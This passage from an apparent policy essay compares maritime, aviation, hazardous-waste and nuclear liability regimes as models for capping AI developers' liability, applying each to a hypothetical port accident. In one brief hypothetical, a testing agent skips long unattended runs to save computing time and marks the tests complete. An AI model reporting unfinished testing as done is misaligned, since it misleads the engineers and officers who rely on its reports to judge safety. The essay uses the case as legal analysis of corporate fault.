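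Spanish courts reached the opposite result over the Prestige, a tanker that broke up off Galicia in November 2002 and spilled roughly 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the master of an environmental crime, overturning his acquittal on that charge. It also held that the owner had lost the right to cap its liability because it had acted recklessly, knowing the ship's poor condition. The cap was about €23 million, and Spanish courts later set the damages at more than €1.4 billion. The Supreme Court also held the ship's insurer liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion, but in 2023 an English judge refused to enforce the judgment against the insurer. So the same test can be almost impossible to meet in London but not in Madrid, and breaking the cap does not guarantee that victims are paid. An AI treaty would need to have one court decide on the cap for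 all claimants and require other countries to enforce that decision.

### The Dali

The United States never joined the 1976 convention. Its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets a shipowner limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the freight it was due to earn. To do so, according to the US International Trade Commission, the owner must prove that it had no "privity or knowledge" of the negligence or defect that caused the loss. This is close to the old English rule.

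In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. Its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, sought to cap their liability at $43.7 million. In January 2026 the judge allowed the manager to seek the cap too, although the Act refers to owners (Insurance Journal, *Judge Allows Dali Manager’s Bid to Limit Liability for Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, 2026). He scheduled a sixteen-day trial on the cap alone, to start on 1 June.

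In May the two companies settled with the state of Maryland for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap they had claimed, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). They also settled with the federal government for $100 million and with the families of the dead. On 1 June, with 11 of the original 54 claims left, the judge postponed the trial indefinitely. By then, no court had decided whether the companies could limit their liability.

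The settlement suggests that a cap is worth much less when the owner must prove that it was not itself at fault, although the companies had other reasons to pay. Federal prosecutors had indicted Synergy and one of its superintendents. Lawyers for Baltimore argued that a conviction would conclusively rule out the cap (The Maritime Executive, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, 2026). Maryland said it considered the companies' insurance when it agreed to the sum.

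Most of the remaining claims are for business lost while the port was closed. A 1927 Supreme Court decision bars negligence claims for such losses unless the claimant's own property was damaged. The importers and hauliers in the hypothetical port case would have the same difficulty in an American court, with or without a cap. An AI treaty would have to specify whether it covers purely economic losses.

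An AI treaty on the modern shipping model could provide: "A certified developer may limit its liability to $600 million for one incident, unless a claimant proves that the developer itself intended the harm, or knew that such harm was probable and recklessly went ahead." The claimants in B can prove only carelessness from the logs they obtained, so the cap would still apply. Under the 1969 wording, as English courts applied it to the Marion, the developer would probably lose the cap.

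### A refund for shipowners who followed the safety rules

Large oil spills cost far more than the 1969 cap, so in 1971 governments created the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea. The fund compensated victims for losses above the shipowner's cap and refunded part of the owner's payment. Article 2 of IOPC Funds' *1971 Fund Convention* (1971) describes this refund as relief for the extra burden that the 1969 convention had put on shipowners, and makes it conditional on compliance with safety conventions.

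The treaties came to express these sums in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.03 in January 1985, according to Popp's *Liability and Compensation for Pollution Damage Caused by Ships Revisited*. The owner's cap was 133 SDR per ton of the ship's tonnage, up to 14 million SDR. The oil pollution Fund refunded whatever the owner had paid above 100 SDR per ton, or above 8.33 million SDR if that was less. If a spill from a 40,000-ton tanker did enough damage to reach the cap, the owner would pay victims 5.32 million SDR and get 1.32 million back. The refund could reach about a quarter of the cap for most ships and about 40 percent for the very largest.

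Under article 5(3), the Fund could refuse all or part of the refund if it proved three things. First, the ship had breached one of the listed conventions, which covered oil discharges, safety of life at sea, the loading of ships and the prevention of collisions. The Fund's governing assembly could update this list. Second, the breach resulted from the owner's "actual fault or privity", so a breach that the crew hid from a careful owner did not count. Third, the breach at least partly caused the accident or the damage. If a tanker with too few lifeboats ran aground because of a faulty chart, its owner would still have received the refund. The rule applied even if the country where the ship was registered had not joined the safety convention concerned.

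Victims lost nothing when the Fund refused to cover the last part of the owner's share. The owner or its insurer still owed them the full amount up to the cap, and the Fund still paid compensation above it. The refusal only meant that the owner or its insurer, rather than the oil importers, bore that last part.

The clearest use of this power concerned the Rio Orinoco, an asphalt carrier that ran aground on Anticosti Island in Canada in October 1990 after its main engine failed and its anchors dragged. About 185 tonnes of fuel oil came ashore. Canadian investigators called it a "substandard ship" and found that its equipment, maintenance and crew had made it unseaworthy from the start of the voyage. According to IOPC Funds' *Report on the Activities of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (1996), the Fund's executive committee decided in April 1995 that the ship had breached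 the maintenance rules of the safety of life at sea convention through the owner's fault or privity, and that this breach had wholly caused the pollution. The committee refused the entire refund.

The owner's liability was capped at Can$1.2 million, so the refund would have been about Can$300,000. The Fund had paid out Can$12.8 million. The penalty for sending an unseaworthy ship to sea was therefore a little over 2 percent of the Fund's payout, and the insurer, which had guaranteed the owner's share, probably paid it.

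The refund rule still helped the Fund where breaking the cap could not. In 1993 the Fund had sued the owner and the managing company, arguing that the owner's fault removed the cap, but it gave up in 1994 because neither company was likely to have any assets. A claim against the insurer also looked hopeless, since the insurer had to reimburse only what the owner had paid to victims. The Fund could refuse the refund without finding any assets, because it already held the money. The insurer then announced that it would not sue for the refund.

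The Fund did refund other owners, paying £17,200 after the small tanker Portfield sank at its berth in Wales and about £635,000 after a ferry struck the Agip Abruzzo off Livorno. In another case, the committee postponed its decision and asked its director to suggest that the owner and insurer consider not pressing for the money, according to IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1995). The power to refuse may therefore have given the Fund some leverage, though the sums were small.

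The 1984 protocol, whose text the University of Oregon has published, deleted article 5, which provided the refund. Too few states ratified that protocol, so governments adopted the same substance again in 1992. The protocol's deletion clause contains no explanation. The most likely reason is that the refund was meant to relieve owners of part of their burden, while the revision deliberately increased that burden by raising the maximum cap from 14 million to 59.7 million SDR. Nothing suggests that governments dropped the refund because the safety condition had failed, but they evidently did not value the refund enough to keep it.

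Under a voluntary agreement known as STOPIA, owners of small tankers reimburse the Fund for part of what it pays to victims. According to the UK P&I Club's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement*, the owners' insurers offered this partly to show support for the system and partly to avoid another change to the treaties.

An AI version of the 1971 rule would read: "The compensation fund shall refund a quarter of what a developer has paid to victims, unless the fund proves that the model breached the safety standard through the developer's own fault and that the breach contributed to the harm." The treaty would first have to create a fund and decide who pays into it.

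### Hazardous waste: a capped claim and an uncapped one

The Basel Convention controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries. Its 1999 Protocol on Liability and Compensation is the closest existing text to the link proposed for AI. Article 4 makes the exporter, or whichever other party notified the authorities of the shipment, strictly liable for damage until the disposal company takes possession. The disposal company is strictly liable after that. Under article 12, national law caps this liability, and an annex sets minimum levels for the cap. For exporters, the minimum ranges from 1 million SDR for shipments of up to five tonnes to 30 million SDR for the largest.

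Article 5 adds a separate claim against any person who caused or contributed to the damage by failing to comply with the rules implementing the convention, or by intentional, reckless or negligent conduct. Article 12 expressly states that this liability has no financial limit. If an exporter packs and declares its drums correctly and one bursts for a reason nobody can establish, the victims can claim up to the cap. If the drum burst because the exporter had mislabelled it and a dock worker stored it next to a heat source as a result, the exporter would owe the full damage.

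This test is far easier to meet than the one in shipping, because claimants need not show recklessness or trace the breach to a particular director. Article 5 also covers ordinary negligence as well as breaches, so a company cannot rely on gaps in the rules. Under the same rule, an AI developer that met an incomplete standard but carelessly skipped an obvious test would face uncapped liability. The drawback is that the cap offers little protection, since it holds only when victims cannot prove any fault or breach, which may simply mean that they cannot obtain the documents.

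The Protocol needs twenty ratifications to enter into force and does not appear to have done so. More than two decades after governments adopted it, it had only about a dozen. Governments' discussions have often focused on its compulsory insurance, which many found hard to arrange. Many environmental liability treaties have stalled, whatever their design, so the low number of ratifications is weak evidence against combining a capped claim with an uncapped one. But no court has tested this combination under the Protocol, and a negotiator could not point to any practical experience with it.

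An AI treaty could copy the design in one sentence: "A developer is liable without proof of fault for up to $600 million of harm caused by its model, and without limit for harm to which its negligence or breach of the safety standard contributed."

The table applies the rules to the port case, assuming the developer met a standard that did not cover long unattended runs. Only the claimants in B have the logs.

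| Rule | Who must prove what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 oil convention, as English courts read the phrase | The developer must disprove its own fault | No cap: it owes $3bn and pays $2bn |
| 1976 and 1992 conventions | Claimants must prove intent, or recklessness with knowledge | It pays $600m |
| 1971 refund rule | The fund must prove a breach, the developer's fault and causation | It pays victims $600m and gets $150m back |
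| Basel Protocol | Claimants must prove negligence or a breach for the uncapped claim | It owes B $1.6bn; C and D can claim only within the cap |

### Whose fault is the laboratory's own?

The company that owned the Atlantik Confidence had one shareholder, who was also its only director, so the court readily treated his acts as the company's. A frontier laboratory may have thousands of employees and use AI agents for much of its coding and testing. No court seems to have decided whose fault would count as the laboratory's own under a liability cap, so what follows is an inference from shipping law.

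Suppose an AI agent runs the pre-release tests on the port model. It skips the long unattended runs to save computing time and marks the tests complete. An engineer accepts the result without opening the logs. The head of model releases then signs the approval, and the chief executive sees a one-page summary.

For the purposes of a cap, the agent and the engineer are like a ship's crew. The company may have to pay for their mistakes, but those mistakes do not break the cap. The chief executive is what English law calls the company's "directing mind and will", but knew nothing. The head of releases is harder to classify. International safety rules require every shipping company to appoint a "designated person ashore", who monitors safety and has direct access to top management. One issue in the Solong case was whether that person counts as the shipowner's directing mind and will, according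 to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *MS Solong Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG and Another v Samskip Multimodal* (2026). A laboratory's head of releases or head of safety would raise the same question.

Under the 1976 test, even a positive answer would not help the claimants much, because the head of releases did not know that the runs were missing. A laboratory's cap therefore becomes safer as it delegates more to agents and its managers read less. Under the 1969 test, the Marion judgment would lead to the opposite result, because the managers had no system for checking what the agents had tested. That is a fault of their own, like having no system for replacing old charts.

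A treaty could define a developer's own fault to include any fault of its directors, its chief executive or the officer who authorised the release. Failing to supervise the staff and AI agents who did the testing would count. If fault depends on what the officer knew, the developer could keep bad news from that person. To address this, the treaty could presume that the officer knows whatever employees have reported through the developer's safety channels.

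Agents make it harder to decide what a company knew. Suppose the testing agent wrote in its log that the port agents would probably overwrite shared records during long runs, and nobody read the entry. Because no person knew of the warning, the cap would almost certainly stand under the 1976 wording. If the drafters instead counted every log entry as the company's knowledge, a laboratory whose agents produce millions of entries a day could rarely be sure of its cap, and insurers would charge for that uncertainty. A workable rule might count only the warnings that a reasonable monitoring system would have passed on to the release officer. The court would then have to decide whether the monitoring was reasonable, which is close to deciding whether the developer took care.

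## Two tiers of liability in aviation

Aviation has two-tier liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs passenger claims from most international flights. An airline pays proven losses up to a threshold regardless of fault, and it also pays losses above it unless it can prove that it was not at fault. In shipping, the burden is on the claimant, who has to prove that the owner was reckless to recover more than the cap.

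### How article 21 splits a claim

The airline is liable if an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, caused a passenger's death or bodily injury. Article 21 divides the damages at a threshold per passenger. The threshold was originally 100,000 SDR and rose from 128,821 to 151,880 SDR on 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. ICAO reviews the threshold every five years and adjusts it for inflation. It notified 140 member states of the latest change, according to Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024), and such changes take effect unless a majority of them object.

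Suppose a passenger dies and the family proves a loss of $1 million. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) valued the threshold between the two tiers at about $202,500. The airline owes that much however careful it was, although it can seek a reduction if the passenger's own negligence contributed. It also owes the remaining $797,500 unless it proves that its own negligence or other wrongful conduct did not cause the damage, or that a third party's negligence or other wrongful conduct was the sole cause.

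An airline can fail to prove that it was not at fault even if no one shows that it was careless. In *S. v. Ukraine International Airlines JSC* (2024), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice explained that evidence too thin or too evenly balanced to decide the question counts against the airline. An airline that was even 1 percent at fault owes the whole $1 million, because courts do not divide the damages between it and the third party. The threshold therefore does not cap damages, and IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, circulates a ticket notice stating that "there are no financial limits" for death or bodily injury.

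### Why governments gave up the low cap

The Montreal Convention replaced the Warsaw Convention of 1929, under which courts presumed the airline at fault but limited damages to 125,000 gold francs per passenger, then about $8,300. To recover more, claimants generally had to prove "wilful misconduct". A 1955 protocol doubled the cap and replaced "wilful misconduct" with the test of intent or recklessness that shipping law later adopted.

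The United States considered the caps far too low and in 1965 gave notice that it would leave the convention. It stayed after airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 on flights to and from the country, whether or not they were careless. Over the following decades, other governments and airlines made their own arrangements, so what a family could recover depended on the route and the carrier. In 1992 Japanese airlines voluntarily adopted strict liability up to 100,000 SDR and a reversed burden of proof above it. The Montreal Convention made much the same scheme treaty law.

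The old rules also encouraged lawsuits over paperwork. Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline that issued no ticket lost its cap, even though the missing ticket had harmed nobody. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, families argued that the airline had lost its cap because its tickets printed the notice of the cap in 8-point type instead of 10-point. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1989. Under Article 3 of the Montreal Convention, breaking the ticket and notice rules does not affect the limits on liability. An AI treaty that withdrew protection for any breach of a standard would bring such disputes back. The 1971 oil fund avoided them by requiring that the breach had contributed to the accident.

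### What compliance proves: flight PS752

ICAO's safety and security standards are set out in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, and governments put them into effect through national law. Article 21 of the Montreal Convention does not mention these standards. An airline that followed them can offer its compliance as evidence that it was not negligent, and each court weighs that evidence under its own country's law of negligence.

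The best recent example is Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq and put its own air defences on high alert. About four hours after the attack started, the flight left Tehran for Kyiv. Two missiles from an Iranian air defence unit hit it within minutes and killed all 176 people on board. The airline accepted strict liability for the passengers' deaths, so the trial in Ontario concerned only the upper tier. If the airline proved that it had not been negligent in letting the plane leave, it would owe at most about C$235,000 per passenger.

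The airline's head of aviation security assessed the risk alone on the morning after Orthodox Christmas because he did not want to disturb his colleagues. He concluded that the risk had risen since his assessment two days earlier but was still acceptable. He missed an American notice that banned US aircraft from Iranian airspace and a warning from a risk assessment firm that had raised its rating to "EXTREME". Both were published about two hours or more before take-off. He did not tell the captain about the missile attack.

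According to *Court of Appeal Summaries* (Polyzogopoulos, 2025), the airline argued that other airlines had made the same decision, the relevant governments had permitted the flight and nobody could have foreseen the attack. The trial judge rejected this defence, and the airline lost its appeal in August 2025. She found that complying with Ukrainian law and the airline's own manuals was not enough (Court of Appeal for Ontario, *N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC*, 2025). To show reasonable care, the airline also had to follow ICAO's guidance, above all a manual on flights over or near conflict zones, even though that manual is only advice to airlines and governments. ICAO wrote it after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

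Eight other flights had left Tehran since the Iranian attack began. The court gave this little weight, because the airline had no evidence of how the other carriers had assessed the risk. A court would probably also give little weight to an AI developer's argument that its competitors release models after similar tests.

The PS752 case does not settle how a fully compliant airline would fare. According to the trial judge, the airline's own manual required a safety assessment that nobody carried out. She also rejected the airline's safety and security expert because his knowledge was out of date. The Court of Appeal for Ontario therefore declined to endorse the opposing experts' method as conclusively correct. Such judgments are also rare, according to a lawyer in Law Times' *Litigation among few such cases tried under Montreal Convention, says lawyer*.

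The airline bore the burden of proof on causation as well as on care. It argued that the plane would have left even after a proper assessment. The trial judge thought it "perhaps, unknowable" whether the captain would have gone ahead had he known about the attack, and because the airline had to prove its case, that uncertainty did not help it. The port developer would face the same problem if it had to prove that longer tests would not have revealed the fault in its agents.

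### A security presumption in a treaty that never took effect

The 2009 convention on damage to third parties from unlawful interference with aircraft comes closer to the link proposed for AI. It deals with hijackings and similar attacks that harm people on the ground. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers sharply reduced airlines' cover for such harm, and governments had to provide cover.

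The Centre for International Law's *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009) makes the airline strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the weight of the aircraft, from 750,000 to 700 million SDR. An international fund, financed by charges on passengers and cargo that airlines would collect, would pay up to 3 billion SDR more. If a hijacked 300-tonne airliner caused damage of 5 billion SDR, the airline would owe 500 million SDR and the fund 3 billion SDR. To recover the remaining 1.5 billion SDR from the airline, the victims would have to prove that it or its employees contributed to the event intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

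ICAO's standards matter at this last stage. If an airline proves that it "established and implemented a system" to comply with Annex 17, ICAO's security annex, article 23(4) requires courts to presume that the airline, or its senior management if it is a company, was not reckless. The airline must have a working system, so one guard's mistake would not defeat the presumption. Courts judge compliance against the annex as applied by the law of the airline's home country, even if that country applied it loosely and the victims are elsewhere.

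The presumption seems to add little, because victims have to prove recklessness anyway. It might stop a court from inferring recklessness from the sheer size of a security failure. The convention does not specify what would rebut the presumption, which offers no protection against proof of intent. A similar clause for AI would help a certified developer only in the rare cases where claimants had strong evidence of recklessness, when a court would be least inclined to apply it.

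The convention gives manufacturers much stronger protection. Victims can sue only the airline, the fund and the people behind the attack. This is called channelling, which means placing all liability for an accident on one party. Article 27 also prevents the airline and the fund from recovering their payments from a manufacturer that proves it complied with the mandatory design requirements, so compliance is conclusive. An AI developer resembles the manufacturer more than the airline, so a developer's lobbyist would probably cite article 27 before article 23. The obvious reply is that regulators had approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

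The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore lists the convention as not in force. Under Article 40, it takes effect only after ratification by at least 35 countries that together account for at least 750 million departing passengers a year. A country counts its domestic passengers only if it extends the treaty to domestic flights. The treaty could hardly take effect without most of the large aviation markets. Governments do not seem to have explained publicly why they have not ratified it. They may have lost interest once airlines could buy insurance again, or disliked charging their own passengers for a fund before other countries joined. Nothing suggests that the security presumption was the obstacle, but no court has applied it.

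### Moving the threshold to AI

The two tiers do not transfer to AI accidents unchanged, because an airline knows how many passengers it carries, while an AI developer does not know in advance how many victims an accident will have. At today's threshold, the lower tier for the 167 passengers of PS752 would come to about $34 million, which an insurer can calculate before take-off. In the port case, suppose that 10,000 businesses share the $3 billion loss equally, at $300,000 each. With a threshold of $200,000 per victim, the lower tier comes to $2 billion, which is everything the developer and its insurers have. Proving that it took care would reduce the developer's debt by $1 billion, but it and its insurers would still pay all they have. If the same loss fell on a million people at $3,000 each, the whole $3 billion would be in the lower tier, and neither care nor a certificate would reduce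 the developer's liability.

An AI treaty would therefore need a threshold per accident. Aviation lawyers reached the same conclusion for people on the ground. A companion convention, published by ICAO and adopted on the same day in 2009, covers aircraft accidents that do not involve hijacking. It sets a threshold for each event based on the aircraft's weight and reverses the burden of proof above it. It has not entered into force either. An aircraft's weight is a reasonable guide to the damage it can do in a crash, but training computation is a poorer guide to a model's potential harm, which also depends on how many people use the model and for what.

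Passengers also have a contract with the airline, which can spread the cost of liability across its fares. The hauliers in country D may never have heard of the developer whose model stopped their cargo. They lost money but were not injured, and the Montreal Convention covers that kind of loss only in cases such as delay and baggage, with much lower limits. The airline also operates the aircraft, whereas the developer may have supplied its model to a port operator that decided how to use it. The convention does not cover aircraft manufacturers, whom passengers can sue under ordinary law.

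The third-party fault defence would be particularly important for AI, because some disasters will involve users who misuse a model on purpose. Under the Montreal rule, the developer would escape the upper tier only if the user alone was to blame. If the developer had been even slightly careless with its own safeguards, it would owe full damages, as the Ukrainian airline did although Iran had fired the missiles. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes nearly the opposite, because its safe harbour specifically protects developers against claims over misuse.

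### Where the certificate would enter

An AI treaty could provide: "A developer is liable for harm caused by its model. It is not liable for damages above $600 million per accident if it proves that it was not negligent." A certificate would not affect liability below the $600 million threshold. Above it, the certificate could be evidence of care, as compliance was for the airline. The drafters could also return the burden of proof to the victims by adding: "Courts shall presume that a certified developer was not negligent unless the claimant proves otherwise."

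The table compares the possible effects in the port case. It assumes that separate courts decide in B, C and D, that the certificate alone does not convince any of them that the developer took care, and that only the claimants in B have the test logs. Where the $600 million limit applies, each country receives its proportionate share.

| Effect of the certificate above $600m | B receives (lost $1.6bn) | C receives (lost $1bn) | D receives (lost $0.4bn) | Developer pays |
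|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | $1.07bn | $0.67bn | $0.27bn | $2bn of the $3bn it owes |
| Presumption of care | $1.6bn | $0.2bn | $0.08bn | $1.88bn |
| Conclusive proof of care | $0.32bn | $0.2bn | $0.08bn | $0.6bn |

Under a presumption of care, the developer pays almost as much as it would if the certificate were only evidence, but the money goes to different people. The claimants in B use the logs to rebut the presumption and recover their full loss. Those in C and D, who have no documents, recover 20% of theirs. If nobody had obtained the logs, the developer would pay $600 million, the same as if the certificate were conclusive.

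The Montreal rule works for passengers largely because the airline holds the records and loses if it cannot explain what it did. A presumption of care removes much of the pressure to explain. Drafters could restore some of it by granting the presumption only to developers that give every claimant their complete test records, including records of tests they planned but never ran. Claimants in C and D would then have the same evidence as those in B, although those in D would still have to find the money for a lawyer and an expert who could interpret it.

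## Why nuclear liability ignores whether the operator met safety standards

If a nuclear accident had caused the losses in country D, the claimants there would not need an expert to interpret test records, because the two main treaties on nuclear accidents make the company running the plant liable whether or not it took care. The company owes no less if it met every safety standard, and generally no more if it broke them.

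### The rule in the Paris and Vienna conventions

The Paris Convention of 1960 covers sixteen European countries, including Türkiye. The Vienna Convention of 1963 follows the same principles and is open to countries worldwide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) combines the current Paris text with the governments' official explanation of it.

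Article 3 requires claimants to prove only that their damage resulted from an incident at the plant or from nuclear material that came from it. Article 6 places all liability on the operator. Victims cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, and they cannot sue the operator under any other law. The operator can recover its payments only from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, or from a company that accepted the risk in a contract.

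National law sets the amount of the operator's liability, which article 7 requires to be at least €700 million per incident. A country may go as low as €70 million for an installation that could do little damage, such as a small research reactor, and €80 million for transporting nuclear material. These reductions depend on the type of installation or material, not on the operator's safety record. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security for the full amount. If the security is missing or insufficient, the country where the plant stands must pay the difference, up to at least €700 million. Many of the same countries add public money under a separate convention, and the 2004 *Protocol to Amend the Convention Supplementary to the Convention* raised the total available to €1.5 billion.

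The 1997 amendments to the Vienna Convention set the minimum liability at 300 million SDR, roughly $400 million, and allow a country to cover half of that with public money. For countries that have not ratified the amendments, the minimum is still the $5 million set in 1963, defined by the dollar's gold value at the time.

The operator has few defenses. Under article 9 of the Paris Convention, it owes nothing if the accident was directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Germany and Switzerland reserved the right to hold their operators liable even in those cases. National law may also let a court reduce the compensation of a victim who caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

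Suppose two reactors in a country with a €700 million cap each cause €2 billion of damage. One operator has passed thirty years of inspections, and the other has falsified its inspection records. Both owe €700 million. Shipping law lets victims recover more than the cap if they prove recklessness, but neither nuclear convention does. The dishonest operator may lose its licence and its managers may go to prison, but its victims receive no extra compensation. Some Paris Convention countries set no cap, and there both operators would owe the full €2 billion.

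### Why governments kept safety standards out of the claim

The governments gave several reasons for making operators strictly and exclusively liable. Most of them also weigh against reducing liability for operators that met safety standards, though that is an inference from the governments' explanation.

The Paris Convention's drafters expected victims to struggle to prove negligence in such a complex technology, or even to establish which of several companies was responsible. They also wanted to avoid long suits and countersuits. Reducing liability for operators that met safety standards would bring back much of that litigation. If the convention halved their liability, for example, a court would have to establish what the standard required and what condition the plant was in before the accident to decide whether victims were owed the other half. The best evidence of the plant's condition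 might be inside a building that nobody could enter for years.

They also wanted the risk to be insurable. If victims could sue suppliers, each supplier would need its own cover for the same accident, which would add cost without benefiting victims. Channelling lets insurers commit all the cover they can offer to one company. They can also price a fixed maximum more easily than one that doubles if a court later finds a breach.

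The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the main international safety standards, was founded only three years before governments signed the Paris Convention, and it did not begin its programme of standards for power plants until the 1970s. The standards are still largely advisory. Under the agency's statute, they bind its own operations and the projects it assists, and each country decides whether to adopt them for anything else. A treaty that tied damages to them would have had courts judge some operators by standards their governments had never accepted. The age of the treaties cannot fully explain the omission, because governments amended both treaties after the standards existed and still left compliance out.

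National licensing is probably the main reason nuclear liability ignores whether the operator met safety standards. A company may not run a reactor without a licence, and the regulator can shut the plant down. In court, the licence matters only for identifying the defendant, because the judge must accept as operator whichever company the public authority has designated, normally the licence holder. If a licence also reduced liability, practically every operator would qualify for the reduction. The governments described the convention as a supplement to safety and accident-prevention measures, which they left to other laws.

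Governments also wanted nuclear power to grow. The preamble calls for compensating victims while ensuring that the development of nuclear energy "is not thereby hindered". According to the explanation, operators should also not face excessive liability.

### The objection that this is a subsidy

Critics object that the cap makes the public bear part of the industry's costs, and that operators have less reason to be careful if their conduct does not affect what they owe. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million a year, but with a €700 million cap the operator's expected liability is only €7,000. Better maintenance that halved the risk for €200,000 a year would prevent €500,000 of expected damage annually but reduce the operator's expected liability by only €3,500.

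A discount for compliant operators would further reduce a liability that is already small. Removing the liability cap for operators that broke safety rules would help, but only up to the amount they could pay.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the plant's operator, TEPCO, began provisional payments to evacuees within weeks. Japanese law made TEPCO strictly and exclusively liable, with no maximum. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, but evacuees did not have to wait for that finding or prove it. The law required TEPCO to hold financial security of ¥120 billion, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion. A state-backed body advanced the money, which TEPCO and other Japanese utilities are repaying over decades.

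Defenders of the nuclear rule reply that other pressures make operators careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions, and the operator bears that loss because the convention does not cover it. Regulators can close unsafe plants before anyone is hurt. Insurers also have a reason to watch the operators they cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with operators. Because accidents are too rare for reliable statistics, the insurers model possible causes of an accident when they set premiums.

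US utilities also run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. After an accident at any US plant, every reactor operator may have to contribute to the compensation, so each has a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

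Safety can therefore affect an operator's costs before an accident, even though it does not affect what the operator owes afterwards. This is a good answer to the objection about incentives if regulators and insurers do their jobs, but it does not answer the objection about subsidy. The public still bears most of the cost of the worst accidents, and governments accepted that because they wanted the electricity.

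### A safety condition for governments

Nuclear law does link compensation to safety commitments, but the condition applies to countries rather than operators. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2015, the country where the plant stands must make a first sum available, normally 300 million SDR. If that is not enough, all member countries contribute to a shared fund, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the plant stands.

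An IAEA note points out that, under articles XVIII and XIX, a country with a nuclear installation can join only if it also belongs to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). That convention defines an installation as a civil nuclear power plant on land, so a country with only a research reactor can join without belonging to it.

Members of the safety convention must maintain a licensing system and a regulator that is separate from those who promote nuclear power. They commit to basic safety principles rather than detailed standards, and every three years they report to a meeting where other governments review their performance. They face no fines for poor performance. The condition therefore requires only that a country has accepted these duties, so it could receive critical reviews for years and still draw on the fund.

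The preamble, reprinted in the UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), expresses the hope that a worldwide liability regime will encourage countries to cooperate on safety. The requirement to belong to the safety convention has probably changed few decisions, because almost every country with nuclear power plants belongs to it anyway. Iran appears to be the main exception.

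An AI treaty could copy the condition in one sentence: "The shared fund shall pay for accidents caused by a country's developers only if that country belongs to the AI safety convention." No court would need to examine a certificate, and a victim's compensation would not depend on whether the developer had complied. The drawback is that if country A, where the port developer is based, stayed out of the convention, the claimants in B, C and D would lose access to the fund even if their own governments had joined. The fund could pay them anyway and recover the money from A, but only if A had agreed to that in a treaty.

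### Two AI proposals that leave compliance out

Trout, an independent researcher, would apply the design of nuclear liability to frontier models. Their developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). A developer could not defend itself by showing that it was careful, but it could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

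He would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, and require insurance. Developers may be unable to pay large judgments, so victims could recover more under a high cap backed by insurance than under unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would scale back their activity instead. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's potential benefits justify keeping them affordable.

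Trout expects insurance to correct a bias in who builds frontier models. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, since they invest where others hold back. A premium makes them pay now for an uncertain future loss, at a price the insurer sets. He also expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they did for nuclear power, and then to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Complying with a standard could therefore lower a developer's premium without affecting victims' claims. Trout presents insurance as a complement to regulation, although he thinks insurers might currently be more effective than public bodies.

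The Future of Life Institute would also ignore compliance when assigning liability, but for a different reason. Its model bill for US states, published in July 2026, includes a finding that a company carrying on an ultra-hazardous activity is liable whatever its "fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". The Institute argues that frontier AI carries a risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, and that a few companies profit from the technology, so those companies should pay even when they did everything right.

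The bill would apply to harm above any of several thresholds, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage within twelve months or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover developers that used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run, though each state could choose its own figure. Developers that contributed to the same model, including those that publish its weights, would be jointly liable, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously, or use a contract to pass the cost to its customers.

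The bill does not cap damages or require insurance. It exempts companies that merely use or resell a model from its strict liability, but claimants could still sue them under other laws. Claimants could also sue the developer for negligence, where a certificate might count as evidence. They would have little reason to do so unless the harm fell below the bill's thresholds.

| | Paris Convention | Trout | Future of Life Institute |
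|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable without fault | The operator | The developer | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model |
| Can victims sue others? | No, apart from the insurer in some countries | No | Yes, under other laws |
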